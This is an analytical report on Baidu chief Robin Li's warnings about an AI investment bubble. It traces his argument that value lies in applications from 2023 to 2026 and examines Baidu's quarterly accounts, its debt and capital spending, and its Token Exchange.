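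Something similar happened with fibre-optic cable. Engineers learned to send many colours of light through one strand, each carrying its own data, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. This made internet access cheaper and helped to ruin the companies that had laid the cable.

Falling prices make it easier for companies to profit from AI, as Li wants, but could also make it harder for Baidu and other suppliers to earn back what they have spent. The current shortage of computing power protects suppliers from much of this risk.

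### What central banks and the IMF think

Over the past year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has shifted the emphasis of its warnings from high asset prices to whether AI companies' profits will last. In its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025), the IMF used models to estimate that risky assets, a category much broader than AI, were priced well above their fundamental value. In October 2026 it reported that the companies at the centre of the AI boom had so far been profitable, which had eased the pressure on valuations, according to 金融界's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026). But it still named a fall in AI-related prices as one of three main risks to financial stability, because these profits may not last.

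The IMF now worries more about where the money comes from. In a circular deal, a chip maker might invest $10 billion in a model developer that promises to buy $15 billion of its chips. The chip maker can then report strong demand, some of which it is paying for itself. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes the IMF's review of 14 such transactions since 2023. They involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, together equal to about two-thirds of the $1.4 trillion in future revenue promised in exchange. If one of the developers ran into trouble, its suppliers could lose both their expected sales and the value of their investment.

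These deals resemble the loans that equipment makers such as Lucent gave to telecoms companies around 2000. The deals make demand harder to measure, as the ECB also warns, but they don't show that it is false. A developer may have plenty of customers and need money before those customers pay.

Debt makes excess capacity more dangerous because lenders must be repaid on fixed dates even if customers arrive late, while shareholders can wait. In December 2025, the Bank of England expected outside investors and lenders to finance about half of the spending on AI infrastructure, mostly through debt (*Financial Stability Report*, 2025). It later estimated that the hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, Dow Jones reported. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bank of England figure of about $450 billion for all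 AI debt issued in 2026 by the start of October.

The Bank of England has also questioned the expected benefits of AI. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that in July the Bank mentioned "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", and lists a potential stock market bubble among the threats in the Bank's report. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned on 9 November that the gains investors are paying for may come late or never. He also said that AI investment was one reason the British economy had done better than expected, according to *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

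Kevin Warsh, who chairs the US Federal Reserve, is more confident. He thinks AI may change the economy more than anything else in his lifetime, and expects it to raise how much the economy can produce. Atsi Sheth, chief credit officer at the rating agency Moody's, points out that the large cloud companies entered this boom with plenty of cash. That sets them apart from many telecoms companies of the 1990s, but it is much less reassuring about smaller firms such as CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. CoreWeave's bonds fell in October when investors worried about borrowing costs and the profits of AI laboratories, 凤凰网 reported.

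IMF head Kristalina Georgieva came closest to Li's view. She said in October that people tend to overestimate a new technology's short-term gains and underestimate its long-term ones. She sees a danger that AI won't raise productivity immediately and disappointed people will pull out. Like Li, she expects diffusion to take time, but she explains more explicitly how a delay could cause a crash.

The IMF has modelled three outcomes. In the best one, AI raises productivity and growth while inflation stays under control. In another, AI works but chip makers and builders can't keep up, so prices and interest rates rise first and the gains come later. In the worst one, AI or its profits disappoint, investment falls and share prices collapse. World output would then be 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). The IMF doesn't say which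 outcome is most likely. In its main forecast, it already assumes the boom in demand for AI will moderate, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*.

A 1.1% fall in world output would hurt, but less than the 2008 financial crisis did. People who own AI shares would lose far more.

### AI shares in November 2026

Li spoke during a very bad fortnight for chip shares. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, fell by more than 8% during trading on 5 November, and Reuters' *Tech-stock rout accelerates retreat from the AI trade* (2026) reported that it was down by more than 10% at one point that day. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tech Stocks Give Back Post-Election Gains as Chipmakers Fall* (2026), investors wondered whether newly elected American officials would restrict data centre construction.

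Shares fell again the day before Li's speech. During trading on 16 November, the memory maker Micron was down 7.6%, the chip designer Arm 7.1%, the chip manufacturer TSMC 6.1% and IREN, which runs data centres, 10.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Leads U.S. Index Losses as Chip Shares Fall* (2026). The S&P 500, a broad American index, was down only 1.3%.

If investors agreed with Li that value must move up to applications, they would sell chip makers and buy companies that build on AI. They did something like this in July, when the semiconductor index lost 12% in two days as money moved into software shares (Constantin, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*, 2026). A weaker version of this move happened on 5 November, when shares outside the chip industry held up fairly well (ActionForex, *Post-Midterm Rotation Goes Global as Chip Stocks Slide*, 2026). By 16 November the wider market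 was falling too, which fits a general loss of confidence better than a move into applications.

When Nvidia published its results on 17 November, more than 14 hours after Li spoke, its shares had fallen by more than 36% in a month. Some of this fall probably had little to do with demand for AI, because Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over what AFP's *Head Of China's Baidu Warns of AI 'Bubble' Ahead of APEC Talks* (2026) calls a "widening affair scandal". Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, above the $109 billion that analysts had forecast. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, give or take 3%, compared with the $125 billion that analysts expected. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the shares rose 2.3%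 after the market closed.

Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast for next quarter includes an extra week of sales, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026). Nvidia sold about $8.9 billion a week in the 13 weeks to October, and $130 billion over 14 weeks would be about $9.3 billion a week. Weekly sales would then grow by 4%, whereas quarterly revenue grew by 20% in the quarter just reported. Nvidia has often sold more than it forecast, so growth may not slow this much. But even a forecast of much slower growth matters to investors who have paid for years of fast growth.

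Investors sold shares despite good results. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value in the week of Li's speech, then recovered part of it the following week, according to Dow Jones. In early December the semiconductor index passed 10,000 points and fell 6.4% the next day, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*.

Share prices can swing this much without a bubble. In the share price formula, the price falls 36% if investors who want a 10% return cut their forecast of yearly profit growth from 6% to 3.75%. It falls by the same amount if they still expect 6% growth but want a 12.25% return. Government bond yields rose in 2026, which gives investors a reason to demand a higher return from shares, so part of the fall in AI shares could have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

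## How Li's case for applications developed from 2023 to 2026

Li had already talked about an AI bubble in October 2024 and November 2025. Even earlier, in 2023, he was arguing that the value of AI lies in applications, while Chinese companies were rushing to build their own versions of ChatGPT.

### Too many models

In early September 2023, a week after Baidu got permission to open its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public, Li told a Baidu cloud conference that a model creates no direct value. He said entrepreneurs had little to gain from competing over models and more to gain from applications, according to uSMART's *百度(09888.HK)李彥宏:AI大模型的存在意義在於應用* (2023). He pointed to mobile phones, where two operating systems, Android and iOS, support a huge number of successful apps.

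He wanted "AI-native" applications, which solve problems that older software couldn't solve or solved badly. He set three conditions for them:

- People can use them in ordinary language.
- They make full use of a model's ability to understand, generate, reason and remember.
- They have no more than two levels of menus.

Li hoped that entrepreneurs would build "hit apps" on Baidu's own model, as TechNode's *Baidu to release new version of its large language model* (2023) reported. If they followed his advice, Baidu would have fewer rivals and more customers.

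He put it more strongly on 15 November 2023 at the X-Lake Forum, also in Shenzhen. China had 238 large models by October, up from 79 in June, and Li called the constant development of new ones a huge waste of resources. "We need 1 million AI-native applications, but we don't need 100 big models," he said (Deng, 2023, *Chinese tech companies' frenzy over AI large language models*). He also asked the government to encourage applications. Baidu had launched its own new model, Ernie 4.0, only a month earlier (Confino, 2023, *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*).

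Li was probably right that many of these models were a waste. He said that many had few users, according to the technology site TMTPost. But it was hard to know in advance which ones would matter. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek that same year, and by Li's reasoning China didn't need it. Li had argued that catching up with the biggest technology companies was unlikely and ultimately fruitless, Confino reported. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models at a fraction of the cost.

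The comparison with phones also had a weakness. Li said in Shenzhen that neither China nor the United States had yet produced a great AI-native application. When China later got a very popular one, the chatbot Doubao, it came from ByteDance, which also built models. Doubao had 78.6 million monthly users in January 2025, according to RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025).

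### "Worthless" without applications

On 4 July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Li told the industry to compete on applications instead of models. He said a foundation model without applications is worthless (一文不值), according to Wenhui Bao (2024). He now conceded that the "war of a hundred models" had helped China catch up with the best foreign models, though he still thought it had wasted a great deal of computing power. Chen (2024) reported in *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* that Li described the past year as "shocking announcements today, epic updates tomorrow" and then asked where the applications were.

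Li also warned against a "super-app trap", the belief that an application succeeds only if a billion people use it every day. He preferred "super-capable" applications that do a great deal for a particular industry. His main example was a courier company that used Ernie to take orders. A customer could arrange a delivery by submitting one picture or one sentence, and the average time to place an order fell from over three minutes to 19 seconds. The model could also handle more than 90% of after-sales problems.

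This example is incomplete by the standard Li used in 2026, because he didn't say whether the courier company's profit had risen. The customer saves most of the three minutes, so the company earns more only if the convenience brings in extra parcels. After-sales work is more promising, because a model that answers complaints can lower the wage bill.

Li was most optimistic about agents and expected an ecosystem of more than a million of them, in fields from healthcare to farming, according to *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech* (Liu, 2024). That forecast looks good, since Baidu alone had 37,000 agents in daily use by November 2026. But the number of agents doesn't measure how useful they are, just as the existence of 238 models didn't mean that anyone needed them.

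Li soon had to explain why applications were developing slowly. In an internal speech that reached the press on 11 September 2024, he said everyone had started working on applications the year before, but many still didn't know how to proceed. *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S* (Sun, 2024) quotes him recommending agents because they are easy to start with. He still expected developers to solve the problem by building something, and didn't yet blame the way their customers organised work.

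### The "inevitable bubble" of October 2024

Li's first widely reported use of the word "bubble" came at a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024. He called an AI bubble "inevitable" and compared it with the dot-com boom of the 1990s. "Probably 1% of the companies will stand out and become huge", he said, according to Nasir in *Baidu CEO warns AI is just an inevitable bubble*.

Many headlines, such as Ukrainska Pravda's *Baidu CEO says 99% of AI startups will disappear in the future* (2024), turned this into a prediction that the other 99% would fail. Li's quoted sentence is less extreme, because a company can survive without becoming huge. But he did expect a shake-out, and thought it would be healthy because it would remove "fake innovations or products" that nobody needs.

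The bubble Li described in 2024 consisted of too many AI companies with weak products. He expected the best of them to survive and create enormous value, as Amazon did after the dot-com crash. In 2026 he was instead talking about a lack of profit at the companies that buy AI, which could leave even a very good supplier with too few customers.

Li gave no date for the shake-out, so his prediction could still come true. Two years later, investors were still putting huge sums into model developers such as DeepSeek.

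He also said that one of the main technical obstacles, the accuracy of chatbots' answers, had "pretty much been solved" over the previous 18 months. If so, developers had little reason to wait for better models. But accuracy on single questions isn't enough for agents, whose errors add up over many steps.

At Baidu's conference on 12 November 2024, Li was much more confident about applications. According to Yangfan Chuhai (2024), the theme was "Applications are here", and Li announced that the moment had arrived for AI applications to shine like a sky full of stars. Xinmin Weekly (2025) quotes a more cautious version, in which that moment is about to come.

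In a discussion that afternoon, Li compared AI to an industrial revolution that would take 30 to 50 years to rebuild society. He didn't expect a "super app" within one or two years. The two statements are compatible if many small applications appear early and the economy changes slowly. But the announcement encouraged people to expect results soon, and in November 2026 he admitted that adoption was below expectations.

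### From closed to open models

Li's argument for applications doesn't fit easily with his long opposition to open models. Anyone can download an open model's parameters for free and run it on their own computers, while the owner of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access. If applications create the value, one would expect Li to welcome open models, since they make applications cheaper to build.

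Li told Baidu employees on 11 April 2024 that open models had very little significance. He said they were often small and hadn't been tested on a large scale. Liu (2024) reported in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* that he also rejected the comparison with open software such as Linux, because users of an open model can't see what changes in its parameters. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can read the code, correct it and share the correction, but nobody can read billions of parameters in that way.

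In Shanghai that July, he also argued that open models are slower and more expensive to run than closed models that perform equally well. Open models are weaker at the same size, he said, so they need more parameters and therefore more computing for each answer. He conceded that they were useful for teaching and research. In September he predicted that the gap between models would widen, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024).

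DeepSeek's R1 proved him wrong within months. It was open, cheap and about as good as the best closed models. Baidu changed course in less than four weeks:

1. On 11 February 2025, Li told the World Governments Summit in Dubai that openness makes people curious to try a technology and helps it spread much faster.
2. On 14 February, Baidu said that it would make its next model series, Ernie 4.5, open from 30 June.
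3. On 18 February, Li told analysts that DeepSeek had taught Baidu how much openness can help adoption. TMTPost (2025) called the decision a significant shift from his earlier position.

Baidu had good reason to want more users. In January 2025, Ernie Bot had 13 million monthly users to DeepSeek's 33.7 million, although Ernie Bot had launched in March 2023, well before its main rivals. In March 2025, Baidu made all versions of its chatbot free, weeks earlier than planned, and built DeepSeek's R1 model into its search engine, according to Fortune (2025).

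The reversal was only partial. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how in November 2025 Baidu kept its largest new model, Ernie 5, closed and released the parameters of a much smaller one. Li said at the time that openness was not the key to creating value. He told Campbell (2026), in the Time magazine interview *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, that a developer should use whichever model creates much more value than it costs, whether open or closed.

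That position fits his case for applications much better than his old one did. Before 2025, Baidu sold access to a closed model and had an obvious interest in persuading customers that closed models were better. Li may have sincerely believed it too, since open models were weaker for a time. But his main principle gave him no reason to treat the difference as so important.

### "You just cannot stop investing"

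DeepSeek's success also made investors wonder whether AI needed so much expensive computing. Li told the Dubai summit that it did, saying "you just cannot stop investing" while technology is changing so fast (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*).

Li reasoned that a cheap success depends on expensive experiments. *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels* (Fan, 2025) quotes him as saying that a company may find a shortcut that lets it train a model for $6 million, but only after spending billions to learn which way is right. This is a good argument, but it weakens his complaint from 2023, because some of those billions pay for models that turn out to be useless. Li could answer that he objected to companies repeating the same work and supports experiments in different directions. But it's often hard to tell the two kinds of spending apart before the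 results are in.

Li can sensibly tell a company to keep investing and still warn, as he did in 2026, about total spending that doubles every year, because a single company and the whole industry face different problems. Suppose two cloud companies compete for the same customers. If only one of them stops buying chips, it loses those customers, so each has a reason to keep buying even if both would earn more by slowing down together.

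Li also said in the Dubai talk that the cost of running a model can fall by more than 90% in a year, and that a fall in costs means a similar percentage rise in productivity. The second claim is roughly true for small changes, but a 90% fall lets the same money buy ten times as much, which is a rise of 900%.

The bigger problem is that the cost of running the model is often a small part of what the user spends. In the earlier example, a law firm spends 640 yuan on wages and 60 yuan on AI for each contract. If the price of AI falls by 90%, the firm spends 6 yuan on AI and its total cost drops from 700 yuan to 646, a saving of less than 8%. Most of the saving has to come from the lawyers' time, so cheaper models alone won't raise profits much.

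Li also said that hundreds of thousands of business customers had used large models to get the same results at a tenth of the previous cost. This is hard to reconcile with his statement 21 months later that most companies using AI had not gained. The two statements could both be true if the savings were limited to narrow tasks, because a chief executive could easily miss them. For example, if answering customers' questions makes up 2% of a company's costs, doing it for a tenth of the price cuts total costs by 1.8%.

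Li's claim about robotaxi safety barely changed between Dubai and Shenzhen. In Dubai he also said that robotaxis were at least ten times safer than human drivers, and he gave some support for this by citing Baidu's rate of insurance claims, which was one-fourteenth that of regular taxis or drivers. Insurance claims are a useful indication of safety, but they also depend on where and when the cars drive.

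In April 2025, at Baidu's developer conference in Wuhan, Li widened his argument to include chips. He said that models and chips, however advanced, are "essentially meaningless" without applications, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. Baidu also announced at the conference a cluster of 30,000 of its own Kunlun chips, which could train several very large models at once.

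Baidu did more for application developers that day by cutting prices. Its Ernie X1 Turbo model cost a quarter as much as DeepSeek's R1. TechNode's *Baidu unveils big bets on AI apps and affordable models* (2025) reported that Baidu also launched Xinxiang, an app whose agents could do about 200 types of task, and planned to raise that number to more than 100,000. Li was still trying to improve the supply of applications and assumed that companies would benefit once good, affordable ones existed.

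### The upside-down pyramid

At Baidu World on 13 November 2025, Li compared the AI industry to a pyramid. Chip makers at the base captured most of the value, model developers much less, and application companies least of all. He considered this unhealthy and unsustainable, and said it was why people suspected a bubble. In a healthy industry, he said, the pyramid would be inverted, with applications capturing the most value. He believed this change was already under way, according to GMT8 Press' *Robin Li talks about the controversy of the AI bubble* (2025).

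He told Campbell at the same conference that models realise perhaps a tenth as much value as chips, and applications even less. He didn't say whether "value" meant revenue, profit or the benefit to users, and his argument is much stronger for some of these than for others.

Li's case is strongest for revenue. When customers pay for everything, as in the contract checker example, applications must take in more than models, and models more than chips. If chip makers take in 100 yuan a year and model developers only 10, someone other than those customers is helping to pay for the chips. Even if the chips last five years, they cost 20 yuan a year, twice what model developers take in.

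Profit doesn't have to follow the same pattern, since chip makers can keep most of it for as long as good chips are scarce. That would be bad for application companies, but the industry as a whole could still cover its costs. Li's preference for profit at the application layer is partly a view about who deserves the money.

The benefit to users matters most to the 2026 warning, and is the hardest to measure.

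A year later, profit was still easiest to find among chip makers, so by that measure the pyramid had not turned over. Li had also told Campbell that AI had begun to create value in all kinds of applications over the previous six months. He may have been right about individual cases, but his description of 2026 was much gloomier.

DIGITIMES's *Baidu sets a new Kunlun chip trajectory* (2025) reported that Baidu presented a new plan for its Kunlun chips at the same conference. The plan means Baidu hoped to earn money from chips, at the base of the pyramid, as well as from applications at the top. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li's argument, because more competition in chips could lower their price and help applications.

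### Whether the 2026 warning was new

Li had given most of this warning a year earlier, in the interview with Campbell. He said then that only a few foundation models would survive and that the best opportunities were in applications, "because otherwise, this is going to be just a bubble". He also said that applications must create much more value to sustain the investment in models and chips. His argument depends on that premise, but the reports of his Shenzhen speech don't include it.

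The principle that value lies in applications stayed the same from 2023, but the complaint and the remedy changed.

| | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | Too many similar models | Chips capture too much of the value | Most companies using AI earn no more |
| Remedy | Build applications and agents | Build applications on cheaper models | Redesign companies around AI |
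| Who has to act | Developers | Developers | Companies that use AI |
| Bubble | Inevitable, and healthy in the end | Bound to burst if applications don't succeed | Possible, if users still don't profit |

Li's case for applications developed gradually. In December 2023 he was already telling companies to use models to improve their core business results instead of chasing high test scores, according to TMTPost. Deep News' *Robin Li* (2025) reported him saying in November 2025 that AI stops being a cost and becomes a source of productivity once a company makes it part of its normal work. In November 2026 he developed that idea into a full programme, the smart organisation.

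Li's latest explanation fits the evidence better than his first one, although each new remedy he has proposed has been something Baidu could sell. In 2023 he could reasonably blame a shortage of good applications. By 2026 most companies in the big international surveys were using AI but had gained little from it, so a shortage of products could no longer be the main reason.

Li called a bubble inevitable in 2024, but in 2026 he thought companies could still prevent it. His standard for a successful application had become stricter, though. In 2023 an application only had to be useful and easy to operate, while in 2026 it also had to raise the user's revenue or profit.

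The warning is best understood as a sharper form of Li's earlier view. The newest part was his admission that applications had fallen short, two years after he said they had arrived.

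## What Baidu's own accounts show

Baidu sells products in all four of Li's layers and uses AI heavily in its own offices, so its accounts are a small test of his argument. They also show where he has money at stake. Baidu (2026) published its third-quarter results at 17:00 Hong Kong time on 16 November, the evening before he spoke.

### Which AI products are growing

Baidu's total revenue fell 1% from a year earlier to 30.8 billion yuan in the third quarter, the sixth quarterly fall in a row, according to Phoenix's commentary. The total includes the video subsidiary iQIYI, whose revenue fell 10% to about 6 billion yuan. Revenue from the rest of the company, which Baidu calls Baidu General Business, rose 1% to 25 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *百度三季度营收约308亿元* (2026).

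Revenue from online marketing, which is mainly search advertising, fell 22%, from 15.3 billion yuan to 11.9 billion. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure, which rents out computing and sells access to models, grew 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, roughly offsetting the decline.

Baidu's total AI revenue includes the cloud business and two smaller ones, AI applications and AI-native marketing. The applications include an office agent and the AI features of Baidu's document and storage services. The marketing business sells agents and digital humans to advertisers.

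| Billion yuan | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cloud infrastructure | 4.2 | 8.2 | +4.0 |
| AI applications | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AI-native marketing | 2.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Total AI revenue | 9.6 | 13.2 | +3.6 |

Baidu's cloud revenue grew by 4.0 billion yuan, but its total AI revenue grew by only 3.6 billion because AI revenue outside the cloud business fell by about 7%.

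A year before this decline, AI-native marketing had grown 262%, and Baidu described it as a second source of growth, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

AI now brings in 53% of Baidu General Business revenue, up from 39%. Part of that rise occurred because other revenue fell. If other revenue had stayed flat, the AI share would be about 47%.

Within the cloud business, GPU cloud grew fastest, by 191% in a year and 43% in a quarter. Baidu doesn't publish GPU cloud revenue. If revenue from the rest of the cloud business was flat between the second and third quarters, GPU cloud brought in about 2.7 billion yuan, a third of the cloud total.

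Revenue from outside customers who pay for tokens on Baidu's model platform rose 1,159%, according to 第一财经's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026). The whole market is growing at a similar speed. The research firm IDC estimates that Chinese companies' sales of model access grew almost tenfold in the year to the first half of 2026. It ranks Baidu fourth for language models, behind Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine. The IDC figures appear in a promotional article in Caixin's paid section, and Baidu supplied data for the article.

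### Why profit fell while revenue held steady

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. At Baidu General Business it fell to 39.4% in the third quarter, from 44.5% in the second quarter and 47.3% a year earlier. Direct costs rose 16% over the year while revenue rose 1%, according to Phoenix's finance desk. Baidu mainly blames the costs of its cloud business and the fees it pays to attract users.

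A search engine can show one more advertisement at almost no extra cost, while a cloud company that wants to rent out one more GPU has to buy the chip, house it and pay for its electricity. 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026) puts the usual gross margin on Baidu's search advertising at more than 70%.

That figure allows a rough estimate of what the new revenue is worth.

1. Baidu lost 3.4 billion yuan of advertising. At a margin of 70%, this cost it about 2.4 billion of gross profit.
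2. Gross profit at Baidu General Business actually fell by about 1.8 billion.
3. The rest of the business therefore added roughly 0.6 billion of gross profit, on about 3.7 billion of extra revenue.

Assuming a 70% gross margin on advertising, each extra yuan of revenue from other sources, nearly all of it from cloud, brought in about 15 fen of gross profit, while each yuan of lost advertising took away 70 fen. With a 60% advertising margin, the 15 fen falls to about 6, and with 80% it rises to about 24. Cloud's own margin may be somewhat higher than these estimates, because they include a rise in the fees Baidu pays to attract users, which have little to do with renting out chips.

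The change of business explains only part of the fall since the second quarter. Operating profit at Baidu General Business dropped 56% in three months, from 3.8 billion yuan to 1.7 billion. Lower gross profit accounts for about 1.3 billion of the drop. Most of the other 0.8 billion comes from selling and administrative costs, which rose mainly because Baidu set aside more money to cover customers who might not pay. If those customers rent GPUs rather than buy advertising, this would be an early sign of the trouble Li described.

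Baidu's managers were more cheerful with analysts, saying that the cloud business's profit and margin had both risen from a year earlier and from the previous quarter, and that its investments were paying back faster, according to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026). This can be true even though cloud earns much less per yuan than advertising.

The managers also said that cloud contributes a much larger share of Baidu's profit, but that share can rise without cloud earning more. If cloud had earned 0.5 billion yuan in both quarters, its share would have risen from 13% to 30% just because total profit shrank. Baidu doesn't publish the cloud business's profit, so outsiders can't tell how much of the larger share is real growth.

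### Five profit figures for one quarter

Reports of the results give very different profit figures. Most are correct, but they measure profit differently. "Adjusted" figures leave out certain costs, such as paying staff in shares. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax and depreciation (the yearly charge for assets that wear out or go out of date).

| Measure | Covers | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
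|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | Whole group | 4.43 billion yuan | 4.49 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | Whole group | about 2.2 billion | 1.71 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | Baidu General Business | 2.23 billion | 1.69 billion |
| Adjusted net profit | Baidu's shareholders | 3.77 billion | 2.40 billion |
| Net profit under accounting rules | Baidu's shareholders | loss of 11.2 billion | 1.40 billion |

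The group's operating profit and EBITDA for 2026 come from 凤凰网's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), and those for 2025 from *Baidu Q3 Earnings & Revenues Beat Estimates Despite Y/Y Decline*.

A journalist could therefore write that Baidu's profit rose by 1%, fell by a quarter, fell by more than a third or recovered from a huge loss. The last is the least informative, because the 2025 loss came from a one-time charge of 16.2 billion yuan, which Baidu took when it decided that some of its long-lived assets were worth less than its books stated. Net profit in 2026 also includes gains on investments, which have nothing to do with AI.

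Operating profit at Baidu General Business is the best measure for testing Li's argument because it excludes iQIYI and those investment gains. The group's operating profit fell by about 0.5 billion yuan while EBITDA hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall came from higher charges for equipment and other long-lived assets.

### From few assets to many

In Shenzhen, Li said that AI is turning companies like Baidu from asset-light into asset-heavy ones, The Paper reports. An asset-light company needs little equipment for each yuan it earns. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's capital expenditure was 3.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, or 14% of Baidu General Business revenue. It reached 11.4 billion yuan, or 45%, in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 7.3 billion, or 29%, in the third.

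Baidu's operations don't bring in enough cash to cover its capital expenditure. They produced 2.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, and free cash flow, which is what remains after capital expenditure, was minus 4.7 billion. In the second quarter it was minus 8.3 billion. Baidu's bank loans doubled in nine months, from about 26 billion yuan to 51 billion. The value of the sites and equipment it leases also rose, from 9.3 billion to 25.3 billion.

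Baidu spent 18.7 billion yuan on long-lived assets in the second and third quarters together, and most of that cost doesn't yet show in its profit figures. If the assets last five years, they will add about 0.9 billion yuan a quarter to its costs, more than half of the latest operating profit. They will also bring in rent, which Li is betting will exceed those costs.

Baidu can afford to lose that bet. It has 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, enough to repay its bank loans and then cover a shortfall of 4.7 billion yuan a quarter for about 12 years. A smaller company with the same cash flow would be in serious danger.

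Baidu's contracts also offer it some protection. More GPU cloud customers are paying in advance, and the three largest by contract value all signed multi-year renewals in 2026. One renewal is six times as long as the contract it replaced. A customer with a multi-year contract has to keep paying even if its own applications disappoint, unless it goes bankrupt.

Li promises companies that a smart organisation can run with few assets. Companies that rent their computing can do this only if a supplier owns the chips, and Baidu's accounts show the supplier's side of that arrangement.

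### How the Token Exchange works

Li promoted the Token Exchange (词元所) at the summit as a way to ease the computing shortage. Baidu had officially opened it five days earlier, after about a month of trials. Li compares it to a stock exchange, where good companies find investors.

Many resellers already offer access to popular models at different prices. A buyer who orders tokens from a well-known model can't easily tell whether the reseller is using a cheaper one. The exchange is supposed to solve this.

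1. A supplier applies to join. It can be a model's developer or another company that runs the model on its own chips.
2. Baidu checks the supplier and compares the model's "fingerprint" with the original. It also tests the model's ability, speed and reliability.
3. Buyers compare suppliers by price, response time and the share of requests that succeed.
4. A buyer connects once and can then switch between suppliers without rewriting its software.
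5. Baidu keeps testing the suppliers and turns the results into a credit rating for each.

Baidu earns a fee on the sale even when the customer chooses a rival's model. The exchange lists more than 40 models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Baidu's own Ernie, according to company publicity on Caijing.

The same model can run much more slowly at one supplier than at another. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the same task on GLM-5.3-Flash at two suppliers. One finished in about 9 minutes for 48 US cents, and the other took about 49 minutes and charged 41 cents. The cheaper supplier would be fine for a report that runs overnight but too slow to answer a customer who is waiting.

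The exchange doesn't add any chips, so it can ease the shortage only by finding customers for idle ones. Pan Helin, an adviser to China's industry ministry, says that some small computing centres have capacity they can't sell, while the most powerful chips remain scarce. The exchange could help these centres but will do little for a company that needs the newest GPUs.

It is also still small. TMTPost reported that it handled more than 700 billion tokens a day during the trial. Chinese users and companies were already consuming 200 times as many in March.

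Baidu sells its own models on the exchange while rating the other sellers, so it could easily favour itself in the rankings. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told 中国商报 that the exchange could give Baidu more control over how users reach models, and that it still has to prove it can be fair.

The exchange partly fits Li's argument, because it makes tokens cheaper and more reliable for the companies whose profits he worries about. But Baidu's fees depend on how much customers buy, and Li says that buying more tokens is no sign of success.

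### The share price before and after the speech

Baidu's shares fell 5.37% in New York on 16 November and 5.78% in Hong Kong on 17 November. The Hong Kong price fell from about HK$75.25 to HK$70.90, its lowest close in five years and 56% below its January high. Phoenix's finance desk put the day's low at HK$70.25, while 快马财媒 put it at HK$69.70.

The speech can't have caused the New York fall, because trading there ended at five in the morning Shenzhen time, hours before Li went on stage. The speech isn't needed to explain the Hong Kong fall either. Baidu published its results after the Hong Kong market had closed on 16 November, so investors there couldn't react until the next morning. The two falls are almost the same size, as would be expected if Hong Kong prices were mostly catching up with New York's. The speech may also have had a small effect, but daily prices are not detailed enough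 to distinguish it from the effects of everything else that happened that day.

It is less clear which part of the results investors disliked. Revenue matched the forecasts, and adjusted operating profit and EBITDA beat them. However, Baidu's main app had 604 million monthly users in September, fewer than the roughly 700 million analysts had expected. Technology shares also fell on 16 November, so part of the drop may have had little to do with Baidu.

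A share price of HK$70.90 valued Baidu at about HK$194 billion, or roughly $25 billion. Its cash and investments were worth $41 billion before subtracting debts. Investors seem to expect Baidu to spend much of that money badly, and they are probably not overpaying for Baidu, even if they are overpaying for other AI companies.

### How well Baidu fits Li's description

The share of people using the AI features in Baidu's document and storage services rose 60.7% over the year, while Baidu's application revenue stayed flat. According to 快马财媒, Li has repeatedly said that applications will be more profitable in the long run than selling computing or tokens.

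Weak sales don't prove Li's main claim, though, because it is about the profits of companies that buy AI. Customers may simply prefer other suppliers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 419 million monthly users in September, while Baidu's office agent ranked only tenth among Chinese AI apps. Some of Baidu's customers do report a gain. Baidu says a hotel group that uses one of its agents to set room prices increased room revenue by 10% in its trial hotels.

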